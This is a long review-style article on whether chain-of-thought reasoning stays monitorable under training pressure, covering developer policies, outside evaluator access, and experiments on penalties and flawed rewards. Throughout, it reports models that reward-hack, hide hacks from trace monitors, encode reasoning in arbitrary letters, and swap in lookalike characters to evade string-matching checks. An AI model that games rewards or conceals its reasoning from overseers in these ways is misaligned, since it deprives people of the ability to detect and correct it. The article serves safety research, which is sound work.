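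The example holds $q$ fixed, but a model under this kind of pressure may get better at hiding. As $q$ falls towards $f$, a penalty that used to favour honesty stops doing so, and the monitor's reports become less useful as a warning. A monitor that also reads the output, as in Levy's objection, may keep $q$ high for simple hacks. So the example supports caution about penalties on hard tasks with weak monitors, but it does not show that every penalty will fail.

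### What developers have committed to

OpenAI had made a version of the argument before its 2025 experiment. When it launched o1 in September 2024, it said that monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts in unaltered form, so the company could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users. Because it did not want to show users a chain of thought without that training, it hid the raw text and showed them a summary. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons.

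Hiding traces from users removes one incentive to train on them. Mowshowitz considers users' wish to see the reasoning the biggest incentive to break the rule, because a company that shows traces will want them to be presentable. The other incentives he discusses are that a penalty makes a model look better in the short run and that long traces cost money. He suggests that a model could first reason briefly in private about whether a request is safe to answer openly, and show its full trace only if it is. Alternatively, a separate summariser like the one OpenAI proposed could show the full trace whenever that is safe.

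Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend either showing or hiding traces. Users who can read them may notice and report problems, but companies may then feel legal and reputational pressure to make the traces look safe.

OpenAI's most specific published guidance, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dates from 28 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and describes its guidelines as initial.

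The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI also recommends tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Together, these recommendations are the simplest form of the rule, which is to penalise hacks in the output and leave the reasoning ungraded.

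The guideline is narrower than Mowshowitz's rule in some respects. The Indian Express describes it as restricting what graders see, so it does not obviously cover supervised training on selected traces. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* had already complained that OpenAI still optimised the trace through deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules, and had not shown that this avoids obfuscation. The guidelines also recommend live monitoring that can automatically pause a run. If the monitor reads traces and staff change the training set-up in response to its alerts, some selection pressure remains. OpenAI applies the guidelines only to RL training, not to deployment.

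The guidelines do provide for enforcement inside the company. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. Those responsible for a run should also be held accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. OpenAI said it was already putting the recommendations into practice. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that they would be enough but thought that full implementation would be far ahead of existing practice.

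In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. This is close to the position paper's recommendations, which also included publishing the results and methods. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, then proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they want the criteria for crossing the first limit to focus on monitorability, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

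There is less evidence about Anthropic's original policy. When OpenAI published its recommendation in March 2025, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, wrote that Anthropic had also said this was its policy, and Mowshowitz quoted him. This report is second-hand and does not indicate which models or kinds of training the policy covered. The commenter who criticised deliberative alignment also claimed that Anthropic had originally optimised against the chain of thought, but gave no details. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since exposed traces to graders by accident, so a policy against such training does not always prevent it.

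Researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta signed the position paper. Google DeepMind's signatories include Shane Legg, one of its founders, and Rohin Shah, one of the paper's senior authors. Joshua Saxe signed from Meta. All of them signed as individuals, and the paper states that it does not necessarily represent their employers' views. In 2026, some of the signatories disagreed over the loss of monitorability in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

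No author or endorser listed an affiliation with xAI or a Chinese developer, but that is little evidence of how those companies train their models. DeepSeek's published account of R1, however, describes safety and language rewards that both depended on the trace. These rewards conflict with Mowshowitz's rule, but they may be compatible with Kokotajlo's if DeepSeek kept some other test of the model's thinking out of training.

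A company that follows the rule alone may incur a monitorability tax that its competitors avoid. In 2025 Kokotajlo saw coordination among the leading companies and with government as one way around this. The companies have since made some progress towards it. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. If it adopted a common rule on what graders may see, a company that kept reasoning traces out of its rewards would no longer risk falling behind the other two for doing so.

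### What outsiders can check

An outsider cannot tell from a finished model alone whether its developer followed the rule. A trace may read well whether the developer left it alone or trained it to read well. An uninformative trace may have other causes too, such as a length penalty or spillover from rewards on the output. To find out, someone has to see the training code and the inputs each grader received.

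Outsiders can measure some of the effects if they have the traces. Emmons and colleagues published a prompt that lets any generally capable language model score traces for legibility and coverage at low cost. Anyone can apply it to an open-weight model that reasons in plain text. If a model's traces are hidden, outsiders need the developer's cooperation, because a summary written for users may leave out the passages that matter. Even with the full traces, a good score would not rule out the kind of obfuscation that OpenAI produced, because a trace can be easy to read and appear complete while omitting a hack.

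OpenAI has started to give some outsiders deeper access. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test or analyse AI systems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
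- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claims about training incentives and detectable reasoning are directly relevant to the rule. Apollo is to receive model checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions and access to monitoring systems for the first stage of its work. That could be enough to find out whether a grader saw the chains of thought in the runs Apollo examines, provided the records are complete and OpenAI selects the relevant runs.

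Apollo's reports will leave out some of what Apollo sees. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to attest. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

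OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits has a similar weakness. The company suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published figures for its own models. InfoCom notes that these figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which third parties cannot verify.

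## Output-only training that changed the reasoning anyway

Some critics call the rule too narrow because a developer can follow it exactly and still get traces that hide misbehaviour. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, explains how this can happen even when the grader sees only the output. Other researchers have since found traces that conceal a hack when nobody penalised anything, and when the only pressure on the trace was a routine stabilising term.

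### How pressure on the answer reaches the trace

One of the two mechanisms the ICLR paper describes is generalisation. A model trained to give safe-looking answers may write safe-looking traces too, because nothing in the reward limits the behaviour to answers. Korbak and colleagues had already suggested this, so the paper's claim to be the first to identify the problem is best read as a claim to have demonstrated it.

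The other mechanism arises because the model writes the trace before the answer and conditions the answer on it. If a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, such traces earn more reward on average, and RL reinforces them. This could happen even if the model never carried a habit over from one kind of text to another.

Suppose a grader sees only answers and deducts 1 point from any that look bad. The model gives a bad-looking answer 70% of the time after a trace that openly discusses a hack, but only 10% of the time after a trace that doesn't mention one. If the model starts out writing both kinds of trace equally often, the average deduction is 0.4 points. Open traces do 0.3 points worse than that on average and silent ones do 0.3 points better, so training makes open traces rarer even though the grader never reads them.

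The developer wants much of this. In 100 episodes at the start, the model produces 50 open traces and gives 40 bad answers, 35 of them after an open trace. If training reduces open traces to 10 and changes nothing else, the model gives 16 bad answers, 7 of them after an open trace. Bad answers have fallen by 60%, but the share that a trace monitor could catch has fallen from 88% to 44%. OpenAI's penalised model similarly cheated less overall, but less of its cheating was visible.

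### Blocking the two mechanisms

In the policy gradient, generalisation comes from the sum over output tokens, and the reinforcement of safe-looking traces comes from the sum over trace tokens.

A developer could therefore prevent generalisation by using separate networks for the trace and the answer. To stop a penalty on the answer from selecting among traces, the developer could leave it out of the trace's part of the update. If $R_{\text{task}}(y)$ is the reward for doing the task and $p(y)$ is the penalty for a bad-looking output, the update becomes:

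$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, R_{\text{task}}(y) \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{trace}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \big(R_{\text{task}}(y) - p(y)\big) \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{output}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Neither change blocks both mechanisms. With separate networks, training can still reward the trace-writing network for traces that lead to acceptable answers. With the divided reward, one network still writes both the traces and the answers, so habits learned in answers can spread to the traces.

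The ICLR paper introduced two mitigations for the two mechanisms and reports that they gave a Pareto improvement over regular training in monitorability and task performance, meaning a gain on one without a loss on the other. If that holds up in larger training runs, a developer would not have to give up performance to reduce spillover. The mitigations may have other drawbacks. A divided reward doesn't teach the model how to reason its way to an acceptable answer, which could matter when avoiding a bad output takes planning. Two networks are also harder to train and run than one.

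Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks* that obfuscation learned from penalties on outputs can also spread to tasks the model did not train on. A developer who penalised bad outputs in coding, for instance, would therefore also have to test whether the model's reasoning traces on other tasks could still be monitored.

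### Long's test of forbidden thoughts

Before the ICLR paper appeared, Brendan Long suspected that output training affected traces. In *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique?* (2025), he described a few informal tests in which he told Claude what to think about. When he asked it to add two numbers while thinking only in Spanish, its trace was in Spanish. He then gave it a longer arithmetic problem and told it to think only about cute animals and do no maths. Claude began its trace with animal facts but then solved the problem step by step and answered correctly. When he changed the prompt to ask for a single animal fact, Claude skipped the working and answered −32 instead of the correct −18.

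Long found this odd because, if training rewarded only the final answer, Claude should have had no reason to follow instructions about its reasoning, especially when doing so made the answer wrong. He concluded that training a model to follow users' instructions in its outputs had also trained its trace, because one model writes both. He predicted that a model penalised for writing the number 5 in its answers would also avoid it in its reasoning, even where it was useful for the maths. In a later footnote, he wrote that other researchers had run a better version of this experiment. They found that penalising a phrase in ordinary output also removed it from the trace, and that training separate models to write the trace and the output reduced this effect.

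Long's own tests are much weaker evidence because they involved prompts rather than training, so they could not show what caused the behaviour. In an update to *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique?*, he said he now suspected that most of what he saw came from accidental training on the models' chains of thought. Anthropic has since disclosed accidents of that kind. If they explain the results, Claude's obedience came from direct pressure on its chain of thought and is little evidence of spillover. Supervised training on examples of instruction-following could also have produced it.

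Long's follow-up on another model fits the idea that Claude was unusual. Long gave the Spanish addition problem to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The model reasoned mostly in English, with one passage in Spanish, and got the sum right. METR (2026) found more generally that reasoning models have very poor CoT controllability, the ability to shape their traces as instructed while still doing the task. They routinely fail even simple requests, such as leaving out a particular word. So even if some instruction-following carries over from outputs to traces, most models control their traces less well than their outputs. METR found this somewhat reassuring about the risk of models deliberately evading monitors, but began fine-tuning experiments to see how easily the ability could improve.

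### Flawed rewards without a penalty

The ICLR paper concerns training against bad outputs. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Tianyi Lorena Yan and John Hewitt of Columbia University, examines the more ordinary problem of a reward that favours something other than what the prompt asks for. Yan and Hewitt designed three tasks, each with a correct reward and a flawed one.

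| Task | Correct reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an instruction within a word limit | Staying within the limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Equal scores | About 0.9 for the one by Google's Gemini, 0.1 for the one by Claude |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing all 10 tests | Passing some tests but not all |

The researchers trained three open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA. For each task, they trained one copy of each model on the correct reward and another on the flawed one, using the same prompts, and repeated the training with three random seeds. None of the rewards depended on the content of the reasoning trace.

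The models trained on flawed rewards exploited them in at least 93% of cases on the word-limit and scoring tasks, and in 59% to 67% on the coding task. The models trained on correct rewards never did so on the first two tasks. On the coding task, 11% to 15% of their solutions were counted as hacks, because the count included ordinary failed solutions that passed some tests.

A second language model then read each trace alongside the prompt and judged whether the first model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. A stronger monitor did somewhat better than a weaker one on the word-limit and coding tasks, but not on the scoring task, where the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

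On the word-limit task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times the allowed length. On the coding task, some traces contained a draft of the solution, so the monitor could notice that the solution was wrong. In other runs, the traces of the two gpt-oss models shrank to phrases such as "Output code". The result depended on the random seed, so monitorability scores on the coding task varied widely.

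This differs somewhat from OpenAI's experiment, where a penalty removed plans that the model would otherwise have written down. Yan and Hewitt's models may never have had a plan to write down, because a tendency to write at length or prefer one company's responses can become a habit that takes no deliberation. The paper's title also slightly overstates the result. Monitorability was low from early in training and stayed low as hacking rose, so except where traces collapsed, there is little sign that training removed information the traces once contained.

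The traces still had a large effect on the answers. Yan and Hewitt took traces from the models trained on flawed rewards and gave them to untrained copies, which wrote the answers. On the word-limit task, these copies exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of cases. The traces tended to list many topics to cover, which leads to a long answer, but the monitor usually hadn't flagged them. This fits the ICLR paper's second mechanism, in which training reinforces traces that make a rewarded answer more likely.

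Two features of the experiment make the problem look worse than it might be in practice. As in OpenAI's penalty experiment, the monitor did not see the outputs. A monitor that saw them could catch overlong answers with a word count and check the coding solutions against more tests. The flawed rewards also directly contradicted the prompts, while many real flaws involve things that aren't in the prompt.

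To check whether the contradiction mattered, the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt and retrained the models. Monitorability fell for gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron but rose for gpt-oss-120b, which listed enough topics in its traces for the monitor to predict a long answer. Monitorability can therefore be low without an explicit contradiction, and it depends more on whether the model happens to write down something that predicts the behaviour.

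### Describing the reward to the model

Yan and Hewitt also proposed a remedy they call reward description training. The developer first runs RL as usual, saving sample outputs and their scores. A language model reads samples from the five prompts whose scores varied most and suggests eight descriptions of what the reward favours. The developer then tests each description by adding it to the untrained model's prompt, and keeps the one that raises the model's reward most.

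RL then restarts from the untrained model. For each prompt, half the samples are generated with the description added. The updates leave the description out of every prompt, so the model learns to discuss the reward when given an ordinary prompt. The score still depends only on the output, but training reinforces a trace that mentions the flaw if it leads to a higher-scoring answer.

After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%. The researchers also scored how well it could tell which reward a model had trained on. They multiplied the share of traces it flagged from models trained on the flawed reward by the share it left unflagged from models trained on the correct one. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.59, where 1 would be perfect.

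Some of the remaining errors were false alarms. On the scoring task, according to a description of the correct reward, the best answer was as close as possible to a tie, whatever the quality of the responses. Models trained with this description repeated the idea in their traces, and the monitor flagged those traces as cheating.

The method requires a second training run and does little to stop hacking, which fell only from 87% to 79% on average. Most of that drop came from gpt-oss-120b on the word-limit task, where the rate fell from 100% to 45%. The descriptions may be more useful to a developer. One was explicit that the reward favoured responses by Gemini regardless of quality, which is enough to find and fix the flaw without training a second model. However, the descriptions were sometimes wrong. For one model trained on the correct coding reward, the description included a warning that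 valid but unconventional solutions might fail, although the reward depended only on passing the tests.

When the new traces repeat a description the model saw in training, they may not show how it arrived at its answer. This matters more for faithfulness than for monitorability. But a model might also exploit a flaw that the description leaves out, and its trace would then be no more informative about that flaw than before.

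### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

The UK AI Security Institute's work on the KL penalty concerns a different kind of pressure. The institute trained open-weight models on coding problems with three known flaws in the grading. The prompt described the flaws and asked the model not to exploit them. The models solved fewer than 2% of the problems honestly, so exploiting a flaw was almost the only way to earn reward. They learned to exploit the flaws with and without the penalty.

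After their first pair of runs, the researchers repeated the comparison with three random seeds on Olmo-3-32B, and the traces were consistently less faithful with the penalty. They also tested Qwen-2.5-32B. Its traces often didn't match its actions even without the penalty, and the mismatch rate rose to nearly 100% with the penalty. This is better evidence than a single pair of runs, but it comes from a few runs on two models, all with the same three hacks.

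The arithmetic of the penalty suggests a reason. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier copy of the model, the penalty is equivalent on average to adding this reward for each token:

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The extra reward is negative when the trained model gives a token a higher probability than the earlier copy did. The earlier copy would seldom plan to exploit the tests when asked not to, so the trained model is penalized for writing such a plan. If the model needs the plan to find the hack, the reward for passing the tests can outweigh the penalty. If it can find the hack without writing anything, it gets the smallest penalty by producing a trace that looks like the earlier copy's ordinary reasoning. When the institute asked three commercial models to find known exploits in other test environments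 without reasoning, they almost always could.

Even a small penalty may be enough, since it made up only about 2% to 3% of the training objective in the institute's runs. When the researchers applied it only to the output, mismatches fell by roughly half but did not disappear, so the penalty on the trace probably doesn't fully explain them. The more faithful models also did worse on separate tests of misalignment. A set-up that makes hacks easier to see may therefore make a model more willing to misbehave in general, although the evidence for this is as limited as for the main result.

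The KL penalty acts directly on the trace tokens, so it is not strictly spillover. But no grader reads the trace, so a developer could use the penalty and still follow OpenAI's advice about what graders should see. The institute argues that companies that claim not to optimise the chain of thought should disclose whether they use implicit rewards of this kind. That would be a useful addition to the rule, since public accounts of training often leave out such details.

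*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a blog post, found some evidence that traces became more faithful under a length penalty, another common training term. It tested whether traces mention a hint, so the result may not carry over to reward hacking. Still, it suggests that routine training pressures can affect faithfulness differently, so the effects of each should be measured separately.

### Whether spillover is a reason to relax the rule

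If training can damage traces even when graders never see them, a developer might conclude that little is left to protect and that the benefits of direct pressure on traces outweigh the harm. Defenders of the rule can reply that spillover may remove some of the information in a trace, but penalizing the trace may remove more. They can treat spillover as a reason to keep the rule and add other protections, such as separating the rewards for traces and answers.

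OpenAI took a similar position on its own breaches of the rule. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability from the accidents. But OpenAI expects that enough direct pressure would eventually cause one, so it still aims to keep traces away from graders.

The reply is persuasive as long as the trace still contains useful information. It is weaker in cases like Yan and Hewitt's scoring task, where the monitor caught almost nothing. A ban on direct pressure would protect very little there, and the developer might do better to fix the reward or find another source of evidence. But developers usually cannot tell in advance which tasks are like this, and a penalty on one task could affect traces on others.

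Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says it is very plausible that spillover does more harm than the small amount of direct pressure in OpenAI's accidents. It says the same of training new models on text from older ones, which could pass on the older models' uninformative traces. It therefore warns company staff and outside activists against focusing too much on keeping traces out of training. This judgement concerns brief, accidental exposure and does not establish that spillover is worse than a deliberate penalty. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, also from Redwood, describes even accidental exposure as directly harmful because it reduces confidence that a model's traces can be monitored.

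None of these studies compared the two effects under the same conditions. The remaining hacks from OpenAI's penalised model almost all escaped the monitor, while hacks from Yan and Hewitt's models escaped 82% of the time, but these results can't be compared directly because the studies used different models, tasks and monitors. OpenAI's own baseline is a better guide to the effect of its penalty, since that model trained on test results alone and its cheating stayed visible. The baseline shows that an output-only reward can leave traces informative, at least when the model habitually writes its plans down. It does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had penalised bad-looking outputs instead of bad-looking traces.

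*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, also leaves open how much indirect pressure hampers monitoring at scale.

A direct comparison would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same penalty applied to the trace in one run, to the output in another and to neither in a third. Researchers would need an independent count of hacks, like the one OpenAI's honeypot provided, to track the share that the monitor missed during training. They would also need to compare runs with similar levels of hacking, because a penalty that mostly stops the model from cheating can produce the same number of flags as one that mostly teaches it to hide the cheating.

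## Which rewards on reasoning do damage

Other critics call the rule too broad. A reward on the trace can target something unrelated to misbehaviour, such as sticking to one language, and banning such rewards gives up their benefits for little gain in safety. Developers who accept this objection need a way to tell harmless rewards from harmful ones before training. Kaufmann and colleagues propose one in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (2026).

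### Three relations between rewards

The framework splits the reward for an episode with trace $z$ and output $y$ into two parts:

$$R(y,z) = R_{\text{output}}(y) + R_{\text{CoT}}(z)$$

The output reward depends only on the output, as when a program runs the model's code against tests. The CoT reward depends only on the text of the trace, as when a monitor deducts points for its content. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the CoT reward shapes the words in the trace, while the output reward shapes the computation the model performs as it writes them, because that computation determines whether the answer is right. Whether the CoT reward does damage depends on whether the same trace can satisfy both rewards.

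An exam in which a teacher marks the answers and the written working separately gives an everyday example of each relation.

| Relation | Definition | Exam example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | No trace that scores well can describe the computation that earns the output reward | A pupil copies the answers and loses marks if the working mentions it | Falls |
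| Orthogonal | Some trace scores well and also describes that computation accurately | The teacher gives marks for working in capital letters | Stays the same |
| Aligned | Writing a trace that scores well makes the model do computation that improves the output | The teacher gives marks for each correct step | Rises |

A pupil who copies an answer can get full marks only by making up some working. Requiring capital letters would not make the pupil hide the copying, since the pupil could use capitals to admit to it.

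The penalty that Baker and colleagues applied at OpenAI conflicted with the reward for passing the tests. Process supervision, which rewards sound reasoning steps, is the usual example of an aligned reward. Another candidate, from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), is a reward for traces that carry information about the output.

The framework assumes that models start out transparent, meaning that they reason in human language and tend to write down the critical steps of a hard problem. An orthogonal reward should therefore do no harm, because if a clear trace and an obscure one score equally well, training doesn't push the model away from the clear one. The framework also applies mainly to tasks that the model needs the trace to complete.

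### The coin-flip task

Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions on a task in which a model tracks a series of coin flips and reports the final side. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task. The prompt gives the coin's starting side and then only whether each result is the same as or different from the one before. Suppose the coin starts on heads and the next four results are different, different, same and different. The coin goes to tails, heads, heads and tails, so the answer is tails. The model has to carry the current side from each flip to the next, and one mistake reverses the final answer.

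In Kaufmann and colleagues' version, the monitor looked for reasoning about coins, which stood in for any subject a developer might want to detect. One of the CoT rewards was a length penalty, which favours shorter traces. The model still had to track the coin to get the answer right, so it learned to do so in abbreviations. These invented traces for the example above show how that can defeat a monitor:

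| Trace | What a reader can tell |
|---|---|
| "The coin starts on heads. Flip 1 is different, so tails..." | The subject and every step |
| "H T H H T" | The steps, and probably the subject |
| "0 1 0 0 1" | That something with two states changed three times |

The last trace carries out the same reasoning as the first, but a reader could also take it to describe a light switch. Under the length penalty, the model's abbreviations became ambiguous in this way and monitorability fell. Monitorability stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned rewards.

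The length penalty did not target mentions of coins. A developer could add such a penalty just to save money and still lose the ability to tell what the model is reasoning about.

Whether a length penalty conflicts with the task depends on its strength. For 20 flips, a model could name the subject once and then write "heads" or "tails" for each flip in perhaps 30 tokens. A penalty that begins at 100 tokens allows this, but one that rewards every token saved will eventually favour a trace with no label.

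Skaf and colleagues penalised particular words instead of length. Their model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen, replaced "Heads" and "Tails" with "R" and "L" or, in other runs, other pairs of letters. To check that the model was using the letters, the researchers began its trace with a fixed letter regardless of the coin's true state. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, which is close to guessing. Beginning the trace with "Flip 1:" and no letter had no effect. The model was therefore using the letters to track the coin, as it had used the words, and a developer watching only the task score would not have known that the trace had become a code.

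### How well the predictions held up

In Kaufmann and colleagues' other environment, a model inserted backdoors into code and the monitor looked for reasoning about them. Monitorability again fell under rewards that conflicted with the task and stayed high under the others. The researchers used both ordinary RL and in-context RL, in which a model learns from feedback in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

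The prediction that aligned rewards improve monitorability has less support than the other two, because the reported result is only that monitorability did not fall. It may have had little room to rise, since the models were already fairly transparent. Two environments are also a small test, especially when the researchers chose the rewards to represent the three classes.

Kaufmann and colleagues also found that models had much more trouble learning to satisfy rewards in conflict than the others. They attribute this to the models' tendency towards transparency, which training has to overcome. This could explain why some earlier studies found no obfuscation when they put pressure on traces, since the training may have been too weak or too short. It also means that healthy traces early in a run don't show that a reward is harmless. OpenAI's penalised model went through a similar stage, when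 it cheated no more than the baseline and had not yet learned to evade the monitor.

### Length penalties in practice

Developers of reasoning models have a strong incentive to shorten traces, because every token costs money. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's account of training its first reasoning models, describes a mild length penalty. The penalty is zero until a response approaches the maximum length, then rises steadily to 0.1. If the maximum were 20,000 tokens and the penalty began at 16,000, a response of 18,000 tokens would lose 0.05, compared with the 0.9 that a correct answer earns. Most responses would lose nothing, so this penalty is probably orthogonal to the task.

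*Side effects of length penalty in RL* tested a penalty that applies at every length. It trained small models on mathematics with the reward

$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_{\text{len}})\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, $z_{\text{len}}$ is how many standard deviations longer a response is than the average correct response to the same problem, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct response of average length scores 0.8, one a standard deviation shorter scores about 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer scores about 0.71. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length.

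The models then answered multiple-choice questions with hints. As the penalty shortened their traces, the models became more likely to acknowledge relying on the hint. Shorter traces were more faithful even before training, but this accounted for only about 41% of the gain under the strongest penalty, and the experimenters could not explain the rest. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, had reported the opposite, based on a search of traces for keywords such as "professor". The new test used a stricter measure, in which a language model judged whether the trace said that the answer depended on the hint.

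This kind of penalty made traces more informative about hints, but it also encouraged shortcuts. One model had to move a function out of a block of code and return the whole block. It made the necessary changes but often left out later parts that it only needed to copy, and a second model reading the traces could not detect the decision to omit them.

Much harsher limits may stop a model from reasoning at all. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a budget of 50 tokens per problem, and penalised it for going over or under. By the end, the model had mostly stopped doing useful computation and was adjusting filler sentences to hit 50 tokens exactly. When the budget shrank gradually instead, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the reasoning was still generally legible. The paper looked for compressed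 reasoning that still worked but that people could not read, and found no good examples.

The coin-flip result need not contradict this. The state of a coin fits in one character, so a model can compress its reasoning about it without losing anything it needs. Reasoning about a mathematics problem is much harder to compress. If that explains the difference, length penalties are most dangerous on tasks where a short code can express the whole computation, at least for small models. A larger model might also compress reasoning about harder problems, and there is too little evidence so far to rule this out.

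### Rewards for a single language

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is a published case of direct pressure on the reasoning of a model it later released. The reward measures the share of words in the trace that are in the target language and adds this score to the rest of the reward. If the target language is English, a 1,000-word trace with 50 Chinese words and the rest in English gets a language score of 0.95.

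Even small differences in the language reward can create strong pressure. If all 16 attempts at a problem are correct and properly formatted, their scores differ only in the language reward. Suppose 15 traces are entirely in English and the other scores 0.95. DeepSeek divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so that trace gets an advantage of about −3.9 and the others about +0.26, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer. Mistral gives a bonus of 0.1 when the problem, trace and answer are all in the same language. Mistral does not divide by each group's standard deviation, so the bonus remains small compared with the reward for a correct answer.

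In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, the language reward is orthogonal, because a model can write out a plan to cheat as clearly in English as in a mixture of English and Chinese. Most readers will find the English version easier to follow.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that, in a test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the language of the traces consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. Mixing languages may therefore have helped the model a little. Even so, the reward would not conflict with the task, because the model could still describe its reasoning in one language. Mistral reports that its own language reward maintained performance.

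DeepSeek measured benchmark scores and language consistency, neither of which shows whether a monitor could still catch misbehaviour. The reward also did not make R1's traces reliably readable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1 often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into its reasoning before giving a coherent answer.

R1's safety reward is harder to classify. Its grader, which DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, reads the trace as well as the answer. For general questions, DeepSeek used either the safety grader or the helpfulness grader on each prompt, never both. So no other grader rewarded harmful help on a safety prompt, and a model could satisfy the safety grader by reasoning and answering safely. But if the safety grader gives lower scores to traces that discuss a danger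 in order to avoid it, the model has a reason to leave that discussion out.

### Classifying a reward in advance

Kaufmann and colleagues designed the framework so that developers could classify a pair of rewards before any training. That can be hard in practice, as with a penalty for discussing cheating on a coding task. If the tests are sound, an honest solution earns the full reward and the model can describe it openly, so the penalty does not conflict with the reward for passing the tests. If the tests are flawed and the honest solution is hard to find, the two rewards conflict. A developer therefore has to know whether the tests are flawed to classify the pair, and OpenAI's staff learned of the flaws in theirs only after the model had exploited them.

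Rewards on form mostly avoid this difficulty. A model can describe any computation in English or in capital letters, so a developer can classify these rewards without knowing what the model will find. The objection that the rule is too broad is therefore most convincing for rewards like DeepSeek's language reward and least for rewards that judge the trace's content.

Even an orthogonal reward is safe only if training settles on a clear trace rather than an obscure one that scores equally well. In Skaf and colleagues' multiplication task, the traces stayed fairly clear. When the researchers penalised the asterisk, the model wrote "times". When they banned that too, it used the typesetting command for a multiplication dot. After they banned about 70 alternatives, it found a Unicode character that looks almost like an asterisk. A person could follow all of these substitutes, but the program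 searching for banned strings missed each one. On the coin task, the same approach produced arbitrary letters. So the effect of a reward depends partly on who or what reads the trace, and the researchers could not easily have predicted which substitute the model would choose.

The framework also considers one environment at a time, but developers train a single model on many. In another experiment, Skaf and colleagues penalised a model for using certain characters' names, and it learned a code that it also applied to names it had never seen in training. They worry that a model could learn such a habit under a harmless-looking penalty and later use it to conceal something dangerous. Their experiments used simple string matching and did not show this happening, but they do show that a penalty can affect more than the text it targets.

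Some rewards also do not divide neatly into one part for the trace and one for the output. R1's safety grader scores the trace and the answer together, and the length penalty in *Side effects of length penalty in RL* counts the tokens of both. The same problem arises with a monitor that reads actions alongside the trace. Such a monitor might have changed the result of OpenAI's experiment.

### A simple ban or a case-by-case judgement

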